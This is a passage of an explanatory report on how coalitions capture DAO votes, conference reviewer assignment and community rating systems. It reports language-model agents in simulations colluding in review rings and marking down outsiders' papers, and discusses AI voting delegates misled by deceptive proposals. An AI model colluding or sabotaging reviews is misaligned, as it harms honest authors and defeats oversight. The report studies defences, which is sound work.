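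BarnBridge had stopped operating, but its voting system still worked. On 15 July 2026, an attacker who had bought enough of its neglected token passed a proposal that gave them control of its code, according to Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* (2026). The attacker's new code took about $776,000 from users who had never withdrawn their permission for BarnBridge to move their money. Users could lose money even if they held no governance tokens. The day before, a security firm had publicly warned about two old BarnBridge proposals, but hardly anyone was still there to act on the warning.

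The gap between the price of control and the value at stake was widest at Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens and took control of applications holding $9.5 million. Operators halted Neutron and then the larger Cosmos Hub network, which stayed offline for about a day. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

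Another attacker won control of Hifi Finance in a last-minute vote, after which about $1 million in collateral moved (EconoTimes, *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, 29 October 2026). In March 2024, Hifi was one of six DAOs in which Feichtinger and colleagues found at least one holder with more tokens than all the votes then active. It had a two-day timelock at the time, but no guardian who could cancel a proposal. If those settings were still in place in 2026, the delay did not stop the attack.

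### Attempts that failed

Earlier in 2026 an attacker proposed replacing two core contracts of hyUSD, a token basket that had been dormant for over a year on the Reserve platform. Reserve's developers received an automatic alert, investigated and warned the community. Holders then committed enough tokens against the proposal to outvote the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours. This account comes from *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) by Hypernative, which sells the monitoring service that raised the alert. About $80,000 was at stake, plus the governance tokens that holders had staked on hyUSD, which is much less than at BonkDAO.

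Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attacks on Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager that had lost most of its users. In November 2023, a founder's public appeal brought in just enough no votes to defeat the first attacker. Six days later, a different account bought enough tokens to outvote the members. But the members had already begun voting on their own proposal to lock the remaining funds away from everyone forever, and tokens bought after voting began could not be used to block it. The second attacker, who would have received nothing if the proposal passed, accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

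### The earlier record

The largest loss came in April 2022 at Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to hold a steady value. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to gain a two-thirds majority and trigger an emergency function that executed a proposal immediately. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk required proposals to wait 24 hours before the function could execute them, and this proposal's description promised a donation to Ukraine. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, explain that the proposal's code was not on the blockchain during the wait, so nobody could inspect it.

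In July 2024 a group led by a large holder known as Humpy narrowly won a Compound vote to move 499,000 tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group had designed. Opponents called the transfer an attack, while the group said it would earn a return on idle funds. The group gave up the transfer before it took effect, in exchange for a plan for Compound to pay its token holders a share of its income.

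Votes can also settle questions of fact. Polymarket, where people bet on events, refers disputed outcomes to holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not concluded one. Critics blamed a single holder who had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own guidance but refused refunds. A quarter of the votes is not enough to win alone, so it remains unclear whether one holder captured the decision or other voters made the same mistake. In The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues that attacking such a system can never cost more than all its tokens are worth. If the bets that depend on it are worth more than that, an attack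 may be profitable.

### One rich buyer or a coalition

Most of these cases look like the work of one buyer with enough money. A buyer needs nobody's agreement and keeps all the proceeds. A group of existing token holders could instead vote the treasury to themselves without buying anything, but they would have to find one another, agree on how to divide the money and trust that no member would warn the other holders.

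Feichtinger and colleagues worked out when token holders might profit by voting to take a DAO's treasury. If the treasury, excluding the DAO's own token, is worth more than half as much as all the tokens with active votes, the holders of a bare majority of those tokens could take assets worth more than their tokens. At Ampleforth, one of the DAOs they studied, the treasury was worth about five times as much as all the active tokens. They knew of no case in which a majority had taken a treasury this way. When the holders of DigixDAO voted to close it, they divided the treasury among everyone in proportion to their tokens, so the minority lost nothing to the majority.

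The 2024 Compound dispute comes closest to a true coalition, since several participants campaigned and voted together for a shared aim. They did so openly, like the trade association in the earlier example, but they also wanted the money to go into their own vault.

Blockchains record accounts rather than people, which makes it hard to tell a single buyer from a coalition. Messias and colleagues could identify the owners of only 114 of the 3,335 accounts that had voted on Compound. They also found groups of large voters who tended to vote alike, which might reflect coordination or similar interests. At BonkDAO, one wallet made the proposal, others voted and the stolen tokens ended up in a wallet with three keys. One person could have controlled all the wallets and keys, or several people could have worked together. One conjecture is that AI agents that negotiate for their owners might make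 real coalitions easier to assemble.

### Can a valid vote be theft?

BonkDAO's attacker broke no rule in its software, and some observers concluded that the attack was not theft. Phil Fogel, who co-founded a crypto company, told Castro that it was a hostile takeover of an organisation worth less than its assets (*Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, 2026). The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro argued that the attacker had at least bought the votes on the open market, whereas many powerful figures in crypto had been given theirs.

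Patrick Quinn, another lawyer, disagreed. He said a court could still find fraud, theft or unjust enrichment, because permission under one set of rules does not excuse breaking another. Under company law, a court would almost certainly cancel a vote in which a controlling shareholder awarded themselves the company's money. But controlling shareholders owe duties to the other owners, and it is less clear that a DAO's token holders do.

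The comparison to a company takeover is weak. A raider who wants all of a company's assets normally has to buy out the other shareholders, while this attacker bought 1% of the tokens and took a treasury five times that size. The proposal also promised yes voters rewards that, according to Rekt, never arrived, which could support a fraud claim regardless of what the voting rules allowed. Even if no crime was committed, the outcome can still count as capture.

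Even a favourable ruling has to be enforced against someone. A European Central Bank study found that it is hard to tell from public data who is accountable for a DAO's decisions, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*.

### Safeguards and their costs

DAOs can change their voting rules to make takeovers harder. The table gives a rough judgement of whether three common changes would have stopped three of the attackers.

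| Change | BonkDAO | Token of Power | Beanstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher quorum | Probably | No, the attacker held over half of all tokens | No, the attacker had a two-thirds majority |
| An execution delay, with someone able to cancel | Yes, if they noticed | Yes, if they noticed | Yes, if they noticed |
| Voting power fixed before the proposal appears | Yes, unless the attacker bought earlier | No, the attacker already held the tokens | Yes |

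If BonkDAO had used Compound's 4% quorum, its attacker would have needed about $18 million of tokens to take $20 million. But only about 5% of tokens vote in a typical DAO, so the same quorum would block many ordinary decisions. Wango and colleagues discuss quorums that rise with a proposal's importance, which would limit this problem but make the rules harder to follow. Quinn also suggested supermajorities, but requiring a supermajority of the votes cast would not have stopped BonkDAO's attacker, who had 99.9% of them.

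Execution delays also slow urgent repairs. In September 2021, an approved change to Compound contained a bug that let users claim about $50 million in tokens they were not entitled to. Fixing it by vote would have taken the usual week. To avoid such delays, DAOs add emergency shortcuts, like the one Beanstalk's attacker used.

A delay works best when someone can veto the proposal before it takes effect. But whoever holds the veto can also block honest proposals, and an attacker may find it easier to bribe or deceive a few guardians than thousands of voters. After they were attacked, Beanstalk and Indexed Finance both gave control to small groups of key holders, which made them safer but less like DAOs. Neutron's rescuers improvised a veto by halting whole networks, which disrupted everyone who used them.

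Fixing voting power before a proposal appears stops attackers who rely on flash loans or who buy tokens after the proposal appears, as BonkDAO's attacker did. A patient attacker can still buy tokens before making the proposal. The rule also denies a vote to recent buyers and lets people vote after they have sold their tokens. Worse, it can shut out defenders. The holders who saved hyUSD did so by committing more tokens after they saw the proposal, which this rule would have prevented.

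Some DAOs instead require voters to lock up their tokens for weeks or years, so that an attacker cannot sell before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs in their study that did this had suffered a takeover through bought tokens. But locking has also given a single intermediary a majority of the votes in each of three DAOs. Curve, a currency exchange, gives the most votes to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Many prefer to have an intermediary lock the tokens for them. They receive a tradable substitute, and the intermediary keeps the votes. Convex, one of these intermediaries, now controls 53% of Curve's voting power, and others control 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

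A narrower remedy for last-minute votes is Lido's final voting phase, in which holders can only vote no or change a yes to a no. That would have given BonkDAO's members time to respond to the attacker's late vote, if enough of them had been paying attention.

### AI delegates

None of these measures gets more people to vote. Buterin told The Block's readers in January 2026 that people lose interest when they have to make decisions every week, and suggested that AI could reduce the burden. He has also proposed personal voting agents, each voting on one person's behalf according to that person's views. He wants AI to support human judgement rather than take over completely.

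Voting agents could help a lot in a case like BonkDAO's. Agents voting no with slightly more than 1% of the token supply would have defeated the proposal. They would not have needed much skill, since a proposal to send nearly the whole treasury to an unknown wallet is suspicious whatever its text says.

The AI voter that *DAO-AI* tested on old proposals matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This is weak evidence that such agents are ready, because most of the votes were not close. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54% of the time. A voter that approved everything would also have scored well in many DAOs. On Compound, which was not part of the test, it would have matched the outcome of 87% of the proposals that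 either took effect or lost.

A high match rate is even weaker evidence that an agent would reject a hostile proposal, because such proposals are rare. If ten of the 3,383 proposals in the test had been hostile, getting all ten wrong would have lowered an agent's match rate by only 0.3 percentage points. And if a hostile proposal passed, as one did at BonkDAO, the scoring would count a vote for it as correct.

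The old proposals were also written for human voters, whereas an attacker facing AI delegates would write for the delegates. DAO-AI read each proposal's text, the forum discussion, the voting so far and market data, but not the code the proposal would run. Beanstalk's proposal described a donation, and in 2023 an attacker won approval at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, for a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, harmless one. An agent that trusted the descriptions could have approved both. The DAO-AI paper leaves adversarial tests to future work. A more useful test would mix known hostile proposals with ordinary ones and count the attacks the agent missed and the honest proposals it rejected.

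AI delegates could also make the problem worse if many of them use the same model. If such delegates vote with 20% of a DAO's tokens, an attacker who finds a proposal the model misreads may win all of those votes without buying any tokens. A single update from the company that supplies the model could change how all of these delegates vote.

Shared software has already altered votes by accident. For several months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular voting website, recorded votes against proposals as votes for them. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed a result, but people with different opinions all depended on the same program. The use of intermediaries at Curve and Balancer suggests that token holders will hand over their votes when it is convenient, and an AI service that votes for free would make that very easy.

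Using different models and providers would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. It may be safer for agents not to vote, but to read every proposal and warn their owners about large transfers or unfamiliar code. Reserve's developers caught the attack on hyUSD in a similar way. Warnings don't help holders who ignore them, so an owner might also tell the agent to vote no on large transfers unless instructed otherwise. This would also make honest spending proposals harder to pass.

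No AI agent is reported to have planned or carried out any of the takeovers described here. This is weak evidence that none did, because the attackers were mostly anonymous and a blockchain does not record whether a person or a program decided to buy, propose or vote. *Toward Web 4.0* found no unified security framework that treats AI agents as participants in governance rather than as tools.

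## What do reviewer collusion rings show, and can venues contain them?

Someone can take over a DAO by buying votes on an exchange, but nobody sells seats on the small panel that judges a scientific paper. Researchers who want to help one another instead try to influence who reviews which paper. When they do this secretly, they form a collusion ring.

As far as anyone knows, the collusion rings conferences have reported consisted of people. Evidence on how to stop them comes mostly from simulations built on real or realistic conference data. Two of these simulations used AI agents in place of people.

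### How a paper gets its reviewers

Large AI conferences can no longer match papers with reviewers by hand. Xing and Brian (2026) report in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received about 2,400 submissions a decade ago and more than 21,000 in its latest cycle. These conferences recruit many of their authors as reviewers, so people often judge papers that compete with their own.

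Software matches papers with reviewers using three kinds of information. Reviewers look through titles and abstracts and bid by marking the papers they would like to review. A text-matching program compares each submission with each reviewer's earlier papers. Conflict-of-interest rules exclude certain pairs, such as co-authors and colleagues at the same institution.

*Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the conference combined bids and text for about 22,500 papers and 24,900 reviewers. The software gives each pair of reviewer and paper a text score between 0 and 1, then raises it to a power that depends on the reviewer's bid: 0.25 for eager, 0.4 for willing, 1 for no bid and 20 for unwilling. Because the score is below 1, a power below 1 increases it and a large power pushes it towards zero. A reviewer with a text score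 of 0.3 who bids eagerly ends up with 0.74, ahead of a much better match who scores 0.7 and doesn't bid.

In the standard method, the software then picks the assignment with the highest total score, within limits on each person's workload. Bids strongly influence assignments even when a conference adds safeguards, as AAAI did in 2026. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid that year, more than half received only papers they had bid on.

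Bids are useful because text scores are crude and people write better reviews of papers they asked for. But bidding takes almost no effort, and the conference cannot check whether a reviewer's interest is genuine.

### What is known about the rings

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described a ring at an AI conference that he did not name. Its members told one another which papers were theirs, although the conference hid authors' names from reviewers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) quotes his account of how the members then hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts (Sybil identities). They then wrote glowing reviews, and some threatened reviewers outside the ring. Investigators have since found researchers who invented reviewers to approve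 their own papers.

Littman relied on an investigation by the conference's programme chairs and withheld most of the details, so outsiders cannot check the case or learn how many papers the ring got accepted.

More recently, Xing and Brian found public social media posts in which reviewers look for bidding partners at a named conference. New posts appear every submission cycle. The people who answer are often strangers to the poster, so conflict-of-interest rules don't stop them from reviewing each other's papers. In an August letter, AAAI (2026) told its community that it had received reports and supporting evidence of coordinated bidding for its 2027 conference.

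None of this shows how common rings are. In a discussion published by AIhub (2025), one researcher called reviewing rings at conferences the biggest problem of bad practice in publishing, but said he had not seen any of the evidence himself. A successful ring leaves little evidence because an ally's generous review looks like anyone else's. Conferences also rarely publish what their investigations find. Researchers therefore have to test countermeasures on invented colluders.

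### Why strangers keep the bargain

Xing and Brian use game theory to ask why pacts hold between colluders who have just met in a group chat and, unlike old friends, can't rely on trust. When a colluder reviews a partner's paper, writing a falsely positive review brings only effort and risk, because the partner decides separately whether to give the colluder's own paper a good review. Each does better by reviewing honestly, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so in a single encounter neither has a reason to start colluding.

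The bargain can hold if the same people meet again. Suppose a colluder gains 10 from receiving a favourable review and loses 2 by writing one, counting effort and the risk of punishment. A colluder who takes a review without returning it gains 10 once. One who keeps the pact gains 8 at every deadline for as long as the partner also keeps it. If one betrayal ends the pact, and each colluder values the next deadline at a fraction δ of the present one, keeping the pact is at least as good as breaking it when 8/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means δ is at least 0.2. In this simplified model, the threshold is the loss from writing a false review divided by the gain from receiving one.

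Xing and Brian's full model leads to the same kind of threshold. In it, members can enforce the pact because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines come round every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word. If detection is likely enough, no amount of patience sustains the pact. Language models make the pact easier to sustain because they reduce the effort of writing a convincing favourable review. In the example, reducing that effort from 2 to 1 would halve the patience required.

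### Forbidding reciprocal reviews

In the simplest bargain, two researchers review each other's papers, which forms a recognisable pattern called a 2-cycle. Specialists in a small field may end up in one by chance, so a 2-cycle gives them an opportunity to collude but is not evidence that they did.

In *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021) measured how often the opportunity to collude arises. They used 2018 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference, and treated the authors as reviewers because the real reviewers' names were secret. Standard software assigned three reviewers to each paper by text similarity alone. With 900 papers and 450 reviewers, 32% of the reviewers and 15% of the papers belonged to at least one 2-cycle. Adding reviewers who were also authors raised the share of papers in cycles, because more papers then had an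 author in the pool.

Removing the cycles is NP-hard, even under quite restrictive conditions, but as with false ballots, typical cases are easier than the worst case. The best assignment without 2-cycles lowered the total similarity score by at most 0.8% on average. A faster method that took less than 30 seconds lowered it by about 3%, and by hardly any more when it also excluded cycles of three or four people.

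AAAI has since tried this at full scale. In the main phase of its 2026 assignment, the previous year's method would have created 2-cycles between 950 pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers. The new method created none and kept 97.2% of the attainable matching score. Most of the loss came from other safeguards, such as drawing each paper's reviewers from different regions. When Cui and colleagues switched off only the penalty on 2-cycles in a separate test, quality rose by 0.1% and 197 cycles returned.

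For 2027, AAAI has tightened its rule on 2-cycles, in which two researchers review each other's papers. In its main assignment runs, the software may not create any 2-cycle from mutual bids. It heavily penalises other 2-cycles but can still create them, because some topics have very few experts. The programme committee will audit the reviews in any cycle that remains, and sanctions for arranged reviews range from rejection without review to bans of several years.

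Banning 2-cycles has such small drawbacks that a large conference has little reason not to do it, but the ban stops only direct swaps. Boehmer and colleagues point out that researchers can also return favours at a different conference, so that neither conference's assignment contains a cycle.

### Searching the bids for rings

A conference could instead try to find the colluders. Jecmen and colleagues tested whether bids alone could identify them. They used one dataset of real bids from a 2021 conference with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, and another of synthetic bids for 2,446 papers. They assumed all the original bids were honest, added rings that varied in size and in how heavily members bid on one another's papers, and ran several programs designed to find unusually dense groups.

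Honest reviewers formed dense groups too. The real bids contained 13 sets of six people in which everyone had bid on at least one paper by everyone else, although the authorships were partly guesswork because the dataset did not include them. The synthetic data contained six such sets of nine people. People who work on the same problem want to read one another's papers, so a small ring can look just like a small research field.

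When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best detection program's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Members of rings that no program detected got to review up to 30% of their allies' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Large rings were much easier to find. One program identified rings of 16 almost perfectly in both datasets when every member had bid on a paper by every other member.

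False accusations are the more serious obstacle. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reviewers are colluding, and a detector catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest reviewers. It would flag about 120 people, of whom about 100 would be innocent. A conference could reasonably use such a list to keep pairs of reviewers apart or to decide which reviews to read closely, but it shouldn't punish anyone based on it.

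### Text matching as an alternative

Bids are easy to abuse, but dropping them and relying on text similarity would not be safe either, as Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah show in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. Using 3,123 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, they simulated a colluding author and reviewer who altered the text that the matching program compares. Of the reviewers who had originally ranked 1,001st for a paper, 67% rose into the top five, although they did not work on topics similar to the paper's.

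Requiring reviewers to supply ten earlier papers reduced the share of simulated attempts that reached the top five to 19%. Averaging the similarity over all of a reviewer's papers, instead of using only the closest match, reduced that share from 49% to 32%. These tests used about 100 cases each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and a place in the top five does not guarantee the assignment.

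Human reviewers are unlikely to notice that an abstract has been altered. In a randomised trial with 116 samples, reviewers complained more about the altered abstracts but made similar complaints about untouched ones.

### Why a large pool protects a lottery

Conferences could make it harder for allies to meet by assigning papers more randomly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, calculate how much protection this gives. Suppose a paper has R reviewers drawn at random from a pool of A people that includes the author, and m of the others are the author's allies. The expected number of allies among the reviewers, which Li and colleagues call the exposure, is

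E = Rm / (A − 1)

A member of a 20-person ring has 19 allies. If a venue randomly assigns each paper four reviewers from a pool of 10,000, the expected number of allies reviewing that member's paper, E, is 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.0076.

The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. It cannot exceed E because E is the average number of allies on a panel, and every panel with an ally has at least one. For the lower limit, if reviewers are drawn one at a time, each draw misses the allies with probability at most 1 − m/(A − 1), so the chance that all R draws miss them is at most e^(−E). When E is small, the two limits nearly coincide, so the chance is close to E.

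The protection comes from the pool growing while the ring stays the same size. The table shows this effect for a 20-person ring and four reviewers per paper. Its last column gives the minimum chance when the conference grants each ally's bid with 10% probability.

| People in the pool | Exposure E | Chance of an ally under random assignment | Minimum chance when 10% of allies' bids succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
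| 100 | 0.77 | 58% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.8% | 86% |

An ally's top score does not always change the decision, since some papers would be accepted or rejected anyway. In Li and colleagues' simulations, it changed the decision for about 31% of the papers that received it. If 0.8% of a ring's papers receive such a score, about 0.24% should be accepted because of it. The simulated ring in a pool of 10,000 got 0.243% of its papers accepted this way.

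The relevant pool contains only the reviewers who might receive the paper. A conference with 10,000 reviewers may have just 100 who understand a given topic, and a ring's members probably work on the same topic. If the software chooses among those 100, the top row of the table applies, and adding reviewers on other topics does not protect the paper.

### What bids do to that protection

Now suppose that allies can bid, and that the conference grants each bid with probability π before it fills the remaining places at random. All m bids fail with probability (1 − π)^m, so at least one ally reviews the paper with a probability of at least

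1 − (1 − π)^m

The minimum does not depend on the size of the pool. With 19 allies and a 10% grant rate, it is 86% whether the pool holds 100 people or 10,000. Li and colleagues call this minimum the bidding floor.

When 30% of bids are granted, the 20-member ring gets 71.0% of its papers accepted because of collusion, against 0.243% under random assignment in the same pool of 10,000. One friendly review would change only 31% of decisions, but most of the ring's papers face a panel made up largely of allies. On average, 5.7 of the 19 bids succeed, which is more than enough to fill all four places. The model accepts about 27% of papers without collusion, so if the ring's papers are typical, 71% is close to the most it could gain.

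A small ring gains less, but still a lot. For a ring of five, the share of papers won rose from 0.055% under random assignment to 11.2% at a grant rate of 10% and 29.2% at a grant rate of 30%.

By the same formula, a conference must keep the grant rate below 1 − (1 − x)^(1/m) to keep the chance of an ally's review below x. For x = 10%, the limit is 0.55% for a ring of 20 and 2.60% for a ring of five.

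These limits are severe because a conference doesn't know who the allies are and would have to apply them to every reviewer. If no reviewer may have more than a 0.55% chance of receiving a given paper, filling four places takes more than 700 eligible people, and few specialised topics have that many. The 2.60% limit requires only about 150, which is more realistic, but it protects only against small rings. A conference must therefore decide how large a ring to guard against and how much expertise to give up to do so.

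AAAI's 2026 method capped the probability of each reviewer–paper match, although Cui and colleagues do not give the value. The whole set of safeguards lowered the matching score by less than 3%, which suggests that venues can add some randomness without making matches much worse. Xing and Brian put the reduction from an earlier randomised method at 5–15%.

Random assignment also undermines the trust that strangers need to collude. If a partner is not assigned the colluder's paper, the colluder cannot tell whether the partner never bid or bid and lost the draw. The more often partners who bid as agreed lose the draw, the harder it is to know whom to punish. Of the defences Xing and Brian considered, only random assignment weakened enforcement within the pact in this way.

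Conferences can also change how they combine reviews. When Li and colleagues dropped each paper's highest and lowest scores, a ring lost 31% of its advantage in pools of 50. This method resembles the filter that helped language models agree on a number, and it takes almost no extra work. Assigning fewer reviewers to each paper helps rings. In a pool of 1,000 with bidding, going from four reviewers per paper to two raised a five-member ring's success rate from 30% to 46%.

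### Marking down outsiders

Reviewers can also help their own side by giving rivals low scores, which Li and colleagues call sabotage. New conference rules may make this more tempting. AI writing tools have increased the number of submissions, and some venues have responded by restricting who may submit or review. ICLR 2027, for example, limits each author to 20 submissions and counts only people with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. A low score may then keep a competitor from qualifying as a reviewer as well as from publishing the paper.

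A lone reviewer gains very little from sabotage, because it helps every competitor equally. Suppose it pushes one paper below the cut-off, and 100 rejected papers are equally likely to take its place. A reviewer who wrote two of them gains 0.02 acceptances on average. If the reviewer belongs to a ring of five members who each wrote two, the ring gains 0.10, while the reviewer's risk of being caught stays the same. A ring that wants to maximise its members' acceptances therefore has five times as much reason to mark down outsiders.

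Li and colleagues simulated 6,660 conferences using agents that followed numerical rules. Collusion mainly changed which papers got in and left the correlation between scores and true quality almost unchanged. Sabotage reduced that correlation by 0.20.

They also ran 90 conferences with language-model agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents in one research area and lasted ten rounds. Most of the conferences with rings had two rings of five agents each. Each agent learned the rules and payoffs. When it reviewed a rival's paper, it could report its honest score or lower that score by two levels. It could give an ally's paper the top score. Any false score had a 1% chance of being audited, which led to a two-round suspension.

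Ring members marked down outsiders far more often than other reviewers did. A shared goal gives them a rational motive to do this, so Li and colleagues also told ring members to count only their own papers. The table shows how often reviewers took opportunities for sabotage when every agent had the same submission limit.

| Model and goal of ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers | Gap in percentage points |
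|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the ring's papers | 75% | 12% | 63 |
| DeepSeek, own papers only | 39% | 12% | 28 |
| Qwen, the ring's papers | 30% | 13% | 17 |
| Qwen, own papers only | 26% | 15% | 12 |

Without the shared goal, 44% of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen, though Qwen's remaining gap was less than half the size of DeepSeek's. When numerical agents had the same selfish goal, ring members sabotaged slightly less often than others, so the payoffs don't explain the remaining gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards one's own group, which other studies have found in language models.

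The gap may also reflect role-playing. The instructions still told ring members that they belonged to an informal alliance and listed their allies' submissions, which might have prompted the model to play the part of an ally. A useful control would put agents in groups with a neutral label and no suggestion of an alliance. If the gap remained, the case for group bias would be stronger.

The agents also kept their promises remarkably often. DeepSeek's ring members gave allies the top score in about 95% of cases, even when only their own papers counted. The agents were told that the game would probably continue, which can make it rational to honour a pact that people in a single encounter would have good reason to break.

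These rates are not a forecast of how AI reviewers will behave. Li and colleagues assigned the rings in the main comparison, so the experiment does not show that agents would form them unprompted. They also offered sabotage as an explicit option, and the payoffs left out reputation, conscience and the value of an accurate review. The models were small and fast, and Qwen seemed to struggle with the game. At least half of its decisions as an author would have exceeded its budget or submission limit.

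The effect of sabotage also varied. Allowing it raised the total value of the accepted papers by about 8% in DeepSeek's conferences with equal submission limits, but lowered that value in the numerical simulations. One likely reason for the increase is that fewer authors chose to submit nothing. The evidence that ring membership increases sabotage is stronger than the evidence for how sabotage would affect a conference.

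### Why another simulation finds modest effects

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also simulated collusive bidding with language models, and their results at first look much less alarming. They built 140 reviewers from the profiles of real researchers and generated 100 synthetic papers, with 92 of the reviewers as authors. About 18 authors colluded in one condition and about 47 in another, always in rings of two or three. For each conference with collusion, they ran an honest one with the same papers, reviewers and assignment rules.

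When reviewers colluded on bids, the share of targeted papers assigned to at least one ally rose from about 29% to between 72% and 77%. Those allies scored the papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than their honest co-reviewers did. Since each paper had three reviewers, its average score rose by about 0.9 points compared with the honest conference.

The conference as a whole changed much less. The average score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with about 18 colluders, and to 4.72 with 47. The reviewers' top 30 papers included 23 of an independent grader's top 30 in the honest conference, and at least 22 on average in the others.

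Most of the apparent disagreement with Li and colleagues arises because the two studies measure different things. The 71.0% figure is the share of one ring's own papers that it wins through collusion. Twenty people among 10,000 could win nearly all their papers and hardly affect the programme as a whole. In Li and colleagues' numerical simulations, the total value of accepted papers likewise fell by at most about 0.3% when rings of five made up a fifth of each research area and did not sabotage anyone.

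The two studies also use different honest baselines. Li and colleagues compare bidding with a lottery that almost never assigns allies each other's papers. Zhou and colleagues compare dishonest bids with honest ones. Their ring members share a specialty, so allies reviewed more than a quarter of the targeted papers even when bidding honestly. A real conference without collusion is closer to Zhou and colleagues' baseline.

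The studies' numbers agree where they overlap. In CABAL, about 63% of bids on allies' papers led to an assignment. At that rate, the formula for the bidding floor gives a 63% chance of an ally's review for a paper with one ally and 86% for a paper with two. The observed 72–77% lies between these figures, as expected for rings of two or three.

CABAL is limited to a single conference, so nobody can build a reputation or retaliate, and it does not include sabotage. It compares scores and rankings but does not make final acceptance decisions. Its detectors were of limited use. One flagged 89 reviewers to catch 16 of the 18 colluders. Most of the reviewers flagged by a stricter detector were colluders, but it found only about three.

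Collusion can deprive authors of places at a conference even when its effect on the conference as a whole is modest. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person pact raised the chance of acceptance by only 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers in all but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so it would not have shown up in the conference's published statistics.

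## Can coordinated accounts capture flagging and rating systems?

Anyone who sees a post on a social platform can report or rate it, whereas a conference decides who reviews each paper. The platform then acts on the reports and ratings it receives. The evidence on how coalitions exploit this comes from simulations, replays of old votes and a few documented campaigns. People rather than AI agents seem to have run those campaigns, although nobody has identified everyone behind them.

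### Flags compared with votes

Suppose a platform hides any post that five accounts report, and a moderator checks it the next day. If 20,000 people see a post and nearly all think it is fine, five accounts can still hide it because the others have no way to register their view. In a yes-or-no vote among the same 20,000 people, a bloc of five would win only about 51% of the time if everyone else chose at random.

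A larger audience makes the post easier to hide. If one honest viewer in 5,000 reports a harmless post, 20,000 viewers will produce about four reports, and a single hostile account can supply the fifth. The platform could instead wait for reports from 0.1% of viewers, or 20 accounts here. But a dangerous post with a million viewers would then stay up until 1,000 of them reported it.

Timing also helps a coalition, because a flag can take effect before anyone has reviewed the post, whereas a vote takes effect after the count and, in some DAOs, a further delay. If a moderator restores the post a day later, most of its potential readers will have moved on, so the five accounts will still have got much of what they wanted.

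Coordinated accounts can cause a false removal by getting a harmless post hidden, or a false approval by pushing something misleading past a threshold meant to certify it. Removal can be far easier than approval. Birdwatch, a fact-checking programme that Twitter launched in 2021, let volunteers attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version of the programme recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A note with nine helpful ratings out of ten passed, but one more negative rating would have put it below the threshold. A note with five out of ten would have needed another 22 helpful ratings to pass. Researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse the rule, and Twitter replaced it.

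### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter is now X, and its Birdwatch programme is now Community Notes. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programmes. A note leaves the post in place, so a bad decision does less harm than a wrongful takedown. However, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, also say that a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X can display it and about five before X can reject it.

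X publishes the scoring program. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The core of the program predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the platform, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. The program infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

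The program chooses all these values to bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a favourable rating, the program mostly attributes it to viewpoint. X displays a note only if its quality score is above 0.40 and its viewpoint score is close enough to zero.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, Red with a viewpoint of +1 and Blue with a viewpoint of −1. All raters are equally lenient, and the general level is 0.17, roughly its value on the real platform. Fitting only the note's two values gives the following scores.

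| Ratings | Share helpful | Quality score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
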